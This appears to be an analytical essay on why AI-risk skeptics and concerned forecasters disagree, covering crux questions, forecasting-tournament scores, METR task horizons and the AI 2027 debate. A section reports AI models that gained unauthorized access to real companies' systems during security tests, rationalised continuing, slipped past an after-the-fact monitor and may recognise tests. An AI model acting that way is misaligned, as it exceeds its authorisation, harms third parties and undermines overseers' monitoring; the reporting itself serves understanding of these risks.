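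### Are there any shared cruxes?

The two camps had no questions in common among their top five for 2030, ranked by raw value of information (VOI). Most of the concerned camp's questions were about whether anyone could make AI safe. The skeptics' were mostly about concrete dangers, such as an AI influencing an election by itself or developers having to shut down a system that had tried to gain power. Answering one camp's questions would often do little to change the other camp's views.

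The ranking depends on the measure, though. As a share of the maximum, the evaluators' question was worth 0.90% to the median skeptic and 1.35% to the median concerned participant. For the median skeptic, only superforecasters changing their minds ranked higher. The evaluators' question seems to be the one substantial crux the camps shared.

Six questions had no value to the median person in either camp. One was whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Many participants saw little connection with AI risk, and some pointed out that growth had been that fast in the late 1990s. Another was whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before releasing them.

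A third was whether at least four peer-reviewed papers would show AI models in different domains developing goals like gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. This is surprising, because skeptics had complained about the lack of real evidence. But Gus had already reviewed a paper that claimed to show such behavior, and one concerned participant thought it wouldn't be very hard to demonstrate. A demonstration probably has to look dangerous outside the laboratory to change many skeptics' minds.

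McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a companion study, *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about what would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then said how they would respond to each. The experts cared more than the superforecasters about whether anyone had made AI safe, but both groups found questions about concrete harm very informative.

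One question that did well with both groups was whether AI systems would take important freedoms away from many people by 2030. This could mean freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or preventing at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

For the superforecasters, the interview questions that would be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Still, the most informative of them scored only 3.55% of the maximum. The experts were all highly concerned about AI and the superforecasters were relatively skeptical, so McCaslin and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether the groups chose different questions because of their professional backgrounds or their existing opinions about the risk.

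### How reliable are the crux forecasts?

Some answers changed a lot when participants took more time. In the quick version of the question about escalating disasters, a yes would have raised the concerned group's median forecast to 37%. In the in-depth version, it would have lowered it to 17%, though individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

The policy question changed just as much. The quick version asked whether the US would be carrying out at least four of the twelve proposals by 2030, and the concerned camp put the chance at 65%, against the skeptics' 15%. The in-depth version required at least five proposals, which should make a yes less likely. The concerned median fell to 36%, but the skeptical median rose to 50%. The expected increase in disagreement, 7.1% in the quick version, disappeared. More precise rules or the political news that spring may explain some of this, but a ten-minute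 forecast is a weak basis for calling a question divergent.

The forecasts for a "no" are even less certain, because nobody gave them directly. The study's researchers calculated Riley's 33.8% risk if the safety researchers didn't halve their estimates. They used Riley's other three figures, so a careless answer to any of those would have changed the result. This matters most for the evaluators' question, where the expected convergence comes mainly from the forecasts for a "no".

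Some forecasters gave probabilities that could not all be true. Suppose someone forecasts a 10% risk overall, a 50% chance of some event and a 25% risk if it happens. The event alone would contribute 12.5 percentage points of risk, so the risk without it would have to be negative. The researchers dropped 13 answers, about 2% of the total, for inconsistencies.

Participants may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts. Yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the study itself because society was taking AI more seriously. Little research exists on how well people make conditional forecasts, and they rarely get feedback. If the event doesn't happen, nobody can check how it would have changed their forecasts.

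With only eleven people in each camp, luck also affected the rankings. To see how much, the researchers repeatedly drew new groups of eleven at random from the same participants, allowing repeats, and ranked the questions again. The growth question and the safety researchers' question stayed near the top for the concerned camp. The superforecasters' question ranked above each of its rivals in about three-quarters of the skeptics' samples. Most of the other rankings could easily have been different.

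Each person's own best question gives a more encouraging result, with a median value of 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned camp and 9.5% among the skeptics. For a skeptic whose forecast is 1%, the skeptics' figure is like having a 20% chance of learning something that would raise the forecast to 3.4% and an 80% chance of learning something that would lower it to 0.4%. But these figures are probably too high, because picking each person's highest score from more than 30 hurried answers tends to pick out their mistakes too.

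Participants also judged each event separately, so the study doesn't show how their views would change if several surprising events happened together, such as evaluators finding the three abilities soon after an AI had released an improved version of itself. These events are probably related, so their effects can't simply be added up. Several together might shift the camps' views much more than any one alone, or only slightly more if they mostly provided the same evidence.

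## Did the camps change their minds as AI advanced?

Most of the 2023 cruxes run until 2030, but AI advanced fast enough to settle one of the best-known questions early and nearly settle another. FRI has also kept surveying experts and superforecasters. Both groups now expect more from AI than they did, and the superforecasters' expectations have risen more. It is much harder to tell whether they have also become more worried about extinction.

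### The first scores from the 2022 tournament

In September 2025, FRI scored 38 short-run questions from the 2022 tournament, on subjects including AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. On AI, the outcomes surprised nearly everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI actually achieved:

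| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

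The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best high-school students. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the superforecasters had expected AI to win its first gold medal there in 2035, while the experts had expected it in 2030.

The ratios in the last column work like likelihood ratios for deciding whose picture of AI progress to trust. The experts were also wrong, but by less. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence in the experts' favor. However, all four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise counted four times.

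The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, and the experts' forecast was nearly twice the superforecasters'. In both fields, experts expected faster technical change than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

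The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Expecting little change works well on such questions, but it probably made the superforecasters much less accurate on AI.

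Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. The forecasts from superforecasters at the company Hypermind were too low by the widest margin. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

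### Why the scores didn't settle the argument

The most accurate forecasters did not share a view of the long-run risks. FRI divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their forecasts for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts of long-term risk were all close to zero.

This test is limited because the accuracy scores combine AI questions with questions on subjects like carbon capture and nuclear weapons. Someone could score well by correctly predicting that nobody would use a nuclear weapon, even if they understood little about AI. A correlation using only the AI questions would be more relevant, though it would rest on a handful of related results.

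Better forecasts of AI progress may not resolve the disagreement. By 2023, both camps already expected powerful AI by 2100, and the skeptics' main doubt was that it would kill everyone. If an AI wins an Olympiad medal ten years earlier than a skeptic expected, the skeptic should expect powerful AI sooner, but the medal is little evidence of what goals such an AI would have or whether people could stop it.

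The skeptics can't dismiss the result completely, because several of them had argued that dangerous AI would arrive too late to cause extinction by 2100. Faster progress would weaken that argument, unless they say they were wrong only about the timing and AI will still stall soon.

The next group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligence, will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

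### Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts

Since the summer of 2025, FRI has repeatedly surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, superforecasters and the public for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In Wave 8, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, FRI repeated a question from Wave 1 about how important AI would be by 2040. Participants answered using statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

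*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) tracks the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both Wave 1 and Wave 8, so people joining or leaving the panel don't affect the comparison. Over those nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between them by about half. In Wave 1, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade", the level that includes credit cards, as the likeliest. By Wave 8, they most often chose "technology of the century".

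Most participants didn't change their forecasts much. About 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

On some questions, the superforecasters have overtaken the experts:

| Wave 8 forecast | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |
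| Longest tasks completed with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours |
| Most panelists agree that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2047 | 2050 | – |
| Share who expect AI to be good for the US over 20 years | 69.8% | 57.5% | 42.0% |

The first two rows use a measure from the evaluation group METR, which gives AI systems software tasks and records how long each would take a human expert. The measure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before it closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Reaching eight hours would take less than one and a half more doublings, so even the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 may be too late.

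In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters expected advanced AI in 2060, 14 years later than the experts did. The order has now reversed, but this doesn't mean the concerned camp has become more doubtful about AI, because LEAP's experts come from a much wider range of fields than the people FRI recruited for their concern in 2023. The two surveys also defined advanced AI differently. The superforecasters' shift between Waves 1 and 8 is better evidence, because it compares the same people's answers to the same question.

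In the last row of the table, superforecasters expected AI to improve slightly faster than experts did, and more of them thought it would be good for the country. A forecaster with short timelines therefore isn't necessarily more worried about AI.

### A mistake in reporting an early result

In Wave 1, FRI also described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid. It asked participants what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario was the best match. FRI first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one, but the question had not asked how likely each scenario was.

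The answers can't be read as probabilities. Suppose Ana is certain that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario in 2030. Ben thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will choose it and a 70% chance that nobody will. Both could reasonably answer 30%, although Ana expects the panel to disagree about how to describe events and Ben is unsure what will happen.

Readers pointed out the error in late 2025, and the blogger titotal published a detailed explanation of it. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The correction doesn't affect the results on AI's importance or the dates in the table.

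### Has anyone asked about catastrophe again?

FRI came closest in Wave 9, from May 19 to June 10, 2026. It asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, assuming either slow or rapid progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians, which the table compares with those from the 2022 tournament:

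| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

When the LEAP experts assume slow AI progress, their forecasts for 2050 and 2100 resemble those the superforecasters made in 2022, but when they assume rapid progress, their forecasts resemble those the AI experts made that year. This suggests that the two groups disagreed in 2022 partly because they expected AI to advance at different speeds. If so, superforecasters should have become more worried as they came to expect advanced AI sooner.

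FRI's summary doesn't include the superforecasters' medians for this question, so it can't show whether they changed their minds. Averaging the experts' two medians into a single forecast for 2026 would require knowing how likely the experts thought each scenario was. The Wave 1 percentages don't provide those probabilities, because they are predictions about how the panel will vote.

The Wave 9 results give a rough idea of how far a surprise about speed might move people. The experts' forecast for 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. A skeptic at 0.1% who reacted in the same proportion would move to 0.5%. At the end of the 2023 study, the odds implied by the two camps' medians differed 208-fold, so a fivefold increase would leave most of the gap in place even if the concerned forecasters didn't move. The comparison is loose, because the 2023 question was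 about extinction or permanent collapse and skeptics may react differently from experts.

FRI did report both groups' forecasts for a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance and the median expert 62%. They most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. This fits the pattern of 2023, when skeptics expected AI to do substantial harm but thought extinction was very unlikely.

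Wave 10, which ended on July 7, 2026, was about the benefits of AI and had no question about catastrophe. The summaries of these three waves include no forecasts of extinction, the outcome the camps disagreed about most.

### The math problem crux

In 2023, FRI asked both camps how likely AI was to be "responsible for" solving an unsolved Hilbert problem, an unsolved Millennium Prize Problem or the Collatz conjecture by 2030. (The Hilbert and Millennium problems are lists of math problems from 1900 and 2000.) The skeptics' median forecast was 20% and the concerned camp's was 10%.

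On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. The hypothesis, from 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Kai Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it passed several checkers. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

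Alpöge did a lot of the work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But the crux doesn't require an AI to work alone. In their list of questions, Rosenberg and colleagues define "responsible for" to mean that people identified the key pieces of a solution using prompts to an AI system, as judged by a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy. The Riemann proof appears to meet that standard, so the answer should be yes, four years early.

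The skeptics did better here because they had given the event twice the probability that the concerned camp did. They had also been slightly more confident that AI would write long, bug-free programs, giving it a 70% chance while the concerned camp gave it 65%. Someone can doubt that AI will kill everyone and still expect it to become very good at mathematics and programming. Both camps still thought AI was unlikely to solve a Millennium problem by 2030. Even in 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one by 2040.

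Williams asks whether the proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". In 2023, neither camp expected to see it that way. If AI solved one of the problems, the median skeptic would put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%, compared with 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned camp's median would be 20% with a solution and 23.75% without one. Some concerned forecasters may have hoped that an AI this good at mathematics would help make other AI systems safe, but the difference could also be noise in a set of ten-minute forecasts.

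One of AI's most famous achievements resolved a question that, by the forecasters' own account, had little to do with their disagreement.

### Other cruxes, with their exact wording

**Forecasting.** Another crux was whether an AI system in 2030 would forecast the answers to 100 questions more accurately than the median forecast of ten superforecasters. The concerned camp gave this a 33% chance and the skeptics 19%. Half of the questions would have long records of past data, and half, like a small-town mayoral race, wouldn't.

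AI seems to be close. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters on two similar kinds of questions. In May 2026, AI systems matched the superforecasters on questions generated from data. By July, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, which often involve one-off events. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* cautions that the results are more consistent with a tie than a win. FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and estimated statistically how they would have done since. The crux is also about a contest in 2030, so it remains open.

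**Economic growth.** The crux on growth is whether world output in some year before 2070 will be more than 15% above its previous peak. The concerned camp gave this a 43% chance and the skeptics 2%. LEAP's experts were closer to the skeptics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, their median forecast for growth in 2050, assuming rapid AI progress, was 5% in advanced economies and close to 6% in developing ones. They gave a one-in-ten chance that growth in advanced economies would reach 10% that year. These forecasts cover only 2050, while the crux covers any year before 2070, so the experts probably differ less from the concerned camp than it appears.

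**A large accident or attack.** In 2023, the skeptics gave a 3% chance that by 2030 an AI system would kill more than 10,000 people or do more than $10 billion in damage within three days. The concerned camp gave it 17%. The Wave 9 superforecasters considered a smaller disaster, for which 50 deaths were enough to count. They gave it a 70% chance of happening and, if it did happen, a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. This implies roughly a 17% chance by 2031, but the match with the concerned camp's figure doesn't show that superforecasters have adopted that camp's view, because the two events are very different.

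On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This was neither the testing requirement nor the six-month international pause described in two of the cruxes. It also didn't count for FRI's Wave 9 question about governments restricting a new model, because Anthropic had already released both models.

The skeptics' most informative crux was whether the superforecasters' median would reach 5% by 2030. The median was 0.38% in 2022, so the odds would have to rise about 14-fold. The fivefold effect of rapid progress in Wave 9 would raise the median only to about 1.9%. To reach 5%, superforecasters would also need to become more pessimistic about what advanced AI will do.

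The best convergent crux, about whether AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down, depends on how evaluators interpret particular tests.

### Did people update as they said they would?

FRI's published LEAP results don't include new forecasts from the 22 participants of 2023, so there is no direct way to check whether they changed their minds as they said they would. Some of those changes would be hard to detect even with a new survey. A skeptic who updated as promised on the math problems would have moved by 0.02 percentage points, which is probably less than people's answers vary from one day to the next.

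If AI also wins the forecasting contest, the median skeptic's promised update would double their forecast. Together with the math result, this would raise a skeptic's forecast from 0.10% to about 0.24%, if the two events were independent evidence. The concerned camp's two promised updates go in opposite directions and would leave a typical concerned forecaster near 21%. The two camps' odds would then differ by a factor of about 110, compared with 333 at the start of the 2023 study.

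That would be more convergence than eight weeks of discussion achieved. The estimate is probably too high, since both events reflect the same improvement in AI. It also relies on separate group medians, which may not describe how any one person would react.

LEAP gives indirect evidence about the skeptics, most of whom were superforecasters. In 2023, the skeptics said that advances in AI's abilities would barely change their view of the risk. By 2026, superforecasters on the LEAP panel had raised their expectations for AI substantially, and about 70% still expected it to be good for the US. This is roughly what we would expect if the skeptics had described themselves correctly. But someone can expect AI to be good overall and still think there is a 5% chance that it will kill everyone, so the superforecasters' forecasts of extinction could have changed a lot without changing their answers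 about AI's general effect.

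## How have tests and incidents since 2025 been read?

People who disagree about AI often accept the same test results and accounts of incidents but draw different conclusions. Since 2025, they have mostly argued about how fast AI will improve and whether people can control it. Someone can take the skeptical side in one of these arguments and still put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 1% or higher.

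### How long a task can AI complete?

METR tests AI systems on software tasks and fits a curve for each system showing how its success rate falls as the tasks take human experts longer. The system's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do everything a person can do in two hours.

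The growth of these horizons is more certain than their exact length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Some of the early growth was therefore easier than it looked, though this doesn't apply to growth beyond half an hour.

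The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the scenario *AI 2027*, calls the trend, despite its flaws, the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate programming (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that horizons were doubling every 4 months, and Eli Lifland every 4.5. Kokotajlo also moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term refers to the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

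The trend alone can't produce such a date, because forecasters must also decide how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo had assumed three years of human work at 80% reliability, but lowered this to one year after a new model impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon would be enough, or whether any would. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

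The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks METR's trend badly exaggerates what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For the best models in September 2026, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure from Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

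Part of this difference may come from the extrapolation. METR had warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. But METR also gives reasons to expect a large gap between test results and real work. Its tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check most of the answers. The human completion times come from people new to the task, who are slower than someone who already knows the project. METR's *Notes* also report that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a popular programming test.

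The concerned reading could be right even if the gap is large. If horizons in tests and at work both double every four months, a 33-fold gap means that AI would do at work in about 20 months what it can already do in tests. Naam argues that horizons at work grow more slowly than horizons in tests. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, but whether the gap widens is the right thing to measure, because a constant gap would support the AI Futures Project and a widening one would support Naam.

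The two sides' underlying disagreement is about how far skill at tasks with checkable answers carries over to other work. METR added some less checkable tasks in November 2026, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI remains poor at this kind of judgment, companies will still need human researchers even after AI writes all their software.

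### What would faster AI research lead to?

In 2025, METR and FRI ran a small survey to find out what forecasters would conclude from results like these. The participants were 10 superforecasters and 8 experts with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress. The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would see as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

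The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which counts both increases in computing power and better methods. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and better methods halve the computing power needed for the same performance, effective compute has quadrupled.

METR reports these median forecasts:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress becomes three times as fast | 20% | 8% |
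| The same, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | over 18% | under 0.5% |

The second row shows a rare case in which a test result would nearly end a disagreement. The two groups' odds initially differ by a factor of 2.9, but they would differ by a factor of less than 1.2 if AI succeeded at the month-long projects, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their odds. Neither group would learn much from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, because many participants already expected that to happen by 2027.

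The third row covers events such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The groups' odds differ by a factor of more than 40, and assuming progress becomes three or even ten times as fast doesn't close the gap. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions, another case of parallel updating.

Their written reasons help explain this. The experts generally thought that progress this fast would mean AGI had arrived, and that AGI would transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided on whether it would mean AGI, and they expected physical limits and human decisions to prevent extreme effects either way. As in 2023, the groups disagreed less about AI's abilities than about how those abilities would affect the world.

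These medians are fragile because they come from only 18 participants. Some participants also seem to have understood the questions differently, and on several questions individual answers differed by orders of magnitude.

The forecasters may not have long to wait, since the last two-year period that counts begins in January 2027. In early November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. Naam objects that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report, which makes the estimate hard for outsiders to judge.

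### When AI models entered real companies' systems

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during security tests. The company later found a fourth incident. Meta and Google also confirmed in 2026 that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

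The basic facts of Anthropic's incidents aren't in dispute. The models were trying to find a hidden piece of information on a practice computer. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but someone had set up the test incorrectly and left the internet open. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incidents as serious.

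In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to operational failures" and said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought everything was part of a simulation. The models had often written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. About six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless about causing harm.

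A model that honestly believed it was in a simulation would write that it was, but so would a model looking for an excuse to finish its task, so the two couldn't be told apart by what they wrote. Anthropic therefore restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. A model that was honestly mistaken should have stopped when it saw better evidence that the targets were real.

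| Model | How it explained the situation | What the further tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was in a simulation | It usually continued until the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | It was using a copy of the whole internet | It had stopped once it realized its mistake, but continued in most reruns |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company and part of the exercise | It attacked much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorized it |

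The results for Mythos 5 are hard to explain as an honest mistake. Other copies of the model were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real when Anthropic showed them individual pieces of the same evidence without the long history of the task. Opus 4.7 looks more like a model that misunderstood its instructions, although Anthropic still considers it reckless. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant and about what it means for a model to believe something.

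A company has an obvious reason to blame a badly prepared test rather than its own product, so Anthropic's second explanation is more credible than its first. (Anthropic also wants the industry to slow down, and cites the difficulty of testing models as one reason.)

Even the September assessment is compatible with a fairly reassuring view. Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated with each other, hidden what they did or pursued goals beyond their assigned task. It thinks current training methods can probably fix these particular problems, and that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. But it calls the incidents "valuable warning shots", because similar behavior from a more powerful AI could do much more harm, and nobody knows how to train such an AI reliably.

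How worrying this is depends partly on whether outside controls will keep working as AI improves. Two well-known publications disagreed about this before the incidents. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that controls other than training an AI to behave well will help people manage it. *AI 2027* agrees about weaker systems but predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

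The incidents provide some evidence for each position. Anthropic found that its newest monitors, which can interrupt a model as it works, reliably catch this kind of behavior. But another monitor, which reviews activity afterward, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Isolation can also fail. OpenAI had disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

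A bad test setup also can't explain every case. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. This could reasonably reassure someone who trusts developers to fix the problems they find. But the newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated. METR's researchers have also found that recent models are increasingly able to recognize tests of their behavior. The lower rate could therefore mean that the models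 are safer, that they are better at spotting tests, or both.

METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's records and staff. Its investigation could help establish whether the models were mistaken or making excuses. The most useful evidence on the larger disagreement would come from more capable models with real access to the internet. The concerned reading would be much stronger if those models repeatedly got around working protections or hid what they were doing, while the skeptical reading would gain support if protections kept stopping them as their abilities grew.

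### *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* came out in April 2025 and quickly became standard statements of opposing views. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI takes over programming at a leading company, speeds up AI research and becomes superintelligent, all during 2027. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

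At a two-day workshop that July, members of both teams tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised that they couldn't. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

In the statement, both teams thought AI might match or beat human experts on nearly all existing tests by 2027 or 2028. They also wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They agreed that nobody had solved the problem of making AI behave as intended, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that a secret, rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous.

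They also agreed on what would count against Kapoor and Narayanan. The statement uses "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. If companies develop and deploy it within a decade, the "normal technology" view will have failed. The remaining disagreements, as the statement in Asterisk describes them, are mostly about whether this will happen:

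| | Authors of *AI 2027* | Kapoor and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|
| How strong AGI could develop | Companies automate AI research, probably within ten years | AI has to learn from use in the real world, which limits the pace |
| What high test scores mean | Some are important evidence that AI research is close to automation | They say little about how easily AI could do the real job |
| What happens when AI improves itself | Its abilities grow explosively | Other obstacles, such as a lack of real-world data, hold it back |

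The last row matters most to the AI Futures Project. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the team expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and thinks this would make most of Kapoor and Narayanan's arguments about AI's limits irrelevant. Each team can therefore accept the other's description of present-day AI without changing its view of the future.

One of the shared predictions already looks doubtful. Both teams expected that AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI has since solved famous math problems. Whether this counts is debatable, since math isn't always considered a science and people guided some of the work. The *AI 2027* team had "only barely" agreed with this group of predictions, so fast progress should surprise them less than it surprises Kapoor and Narayanan.

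Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have changed their forecasts in both directions. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that AI was improving at about 65% of the predicted speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised this to about 75%.

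A skeptic could conclude from this that the scenario was too aggressive, and would be right. But even two-thirds of the scenario's speed is very fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

Naam's comparison is much less favorable to *AI 2027*. At 80% reliability, the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times those in OpenAI's and Google's internal data. This doesn't contradict the 65% figure, because Naam measured the length of tasks AI can complete at work, while Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged many predictions about how fast AI would progress.

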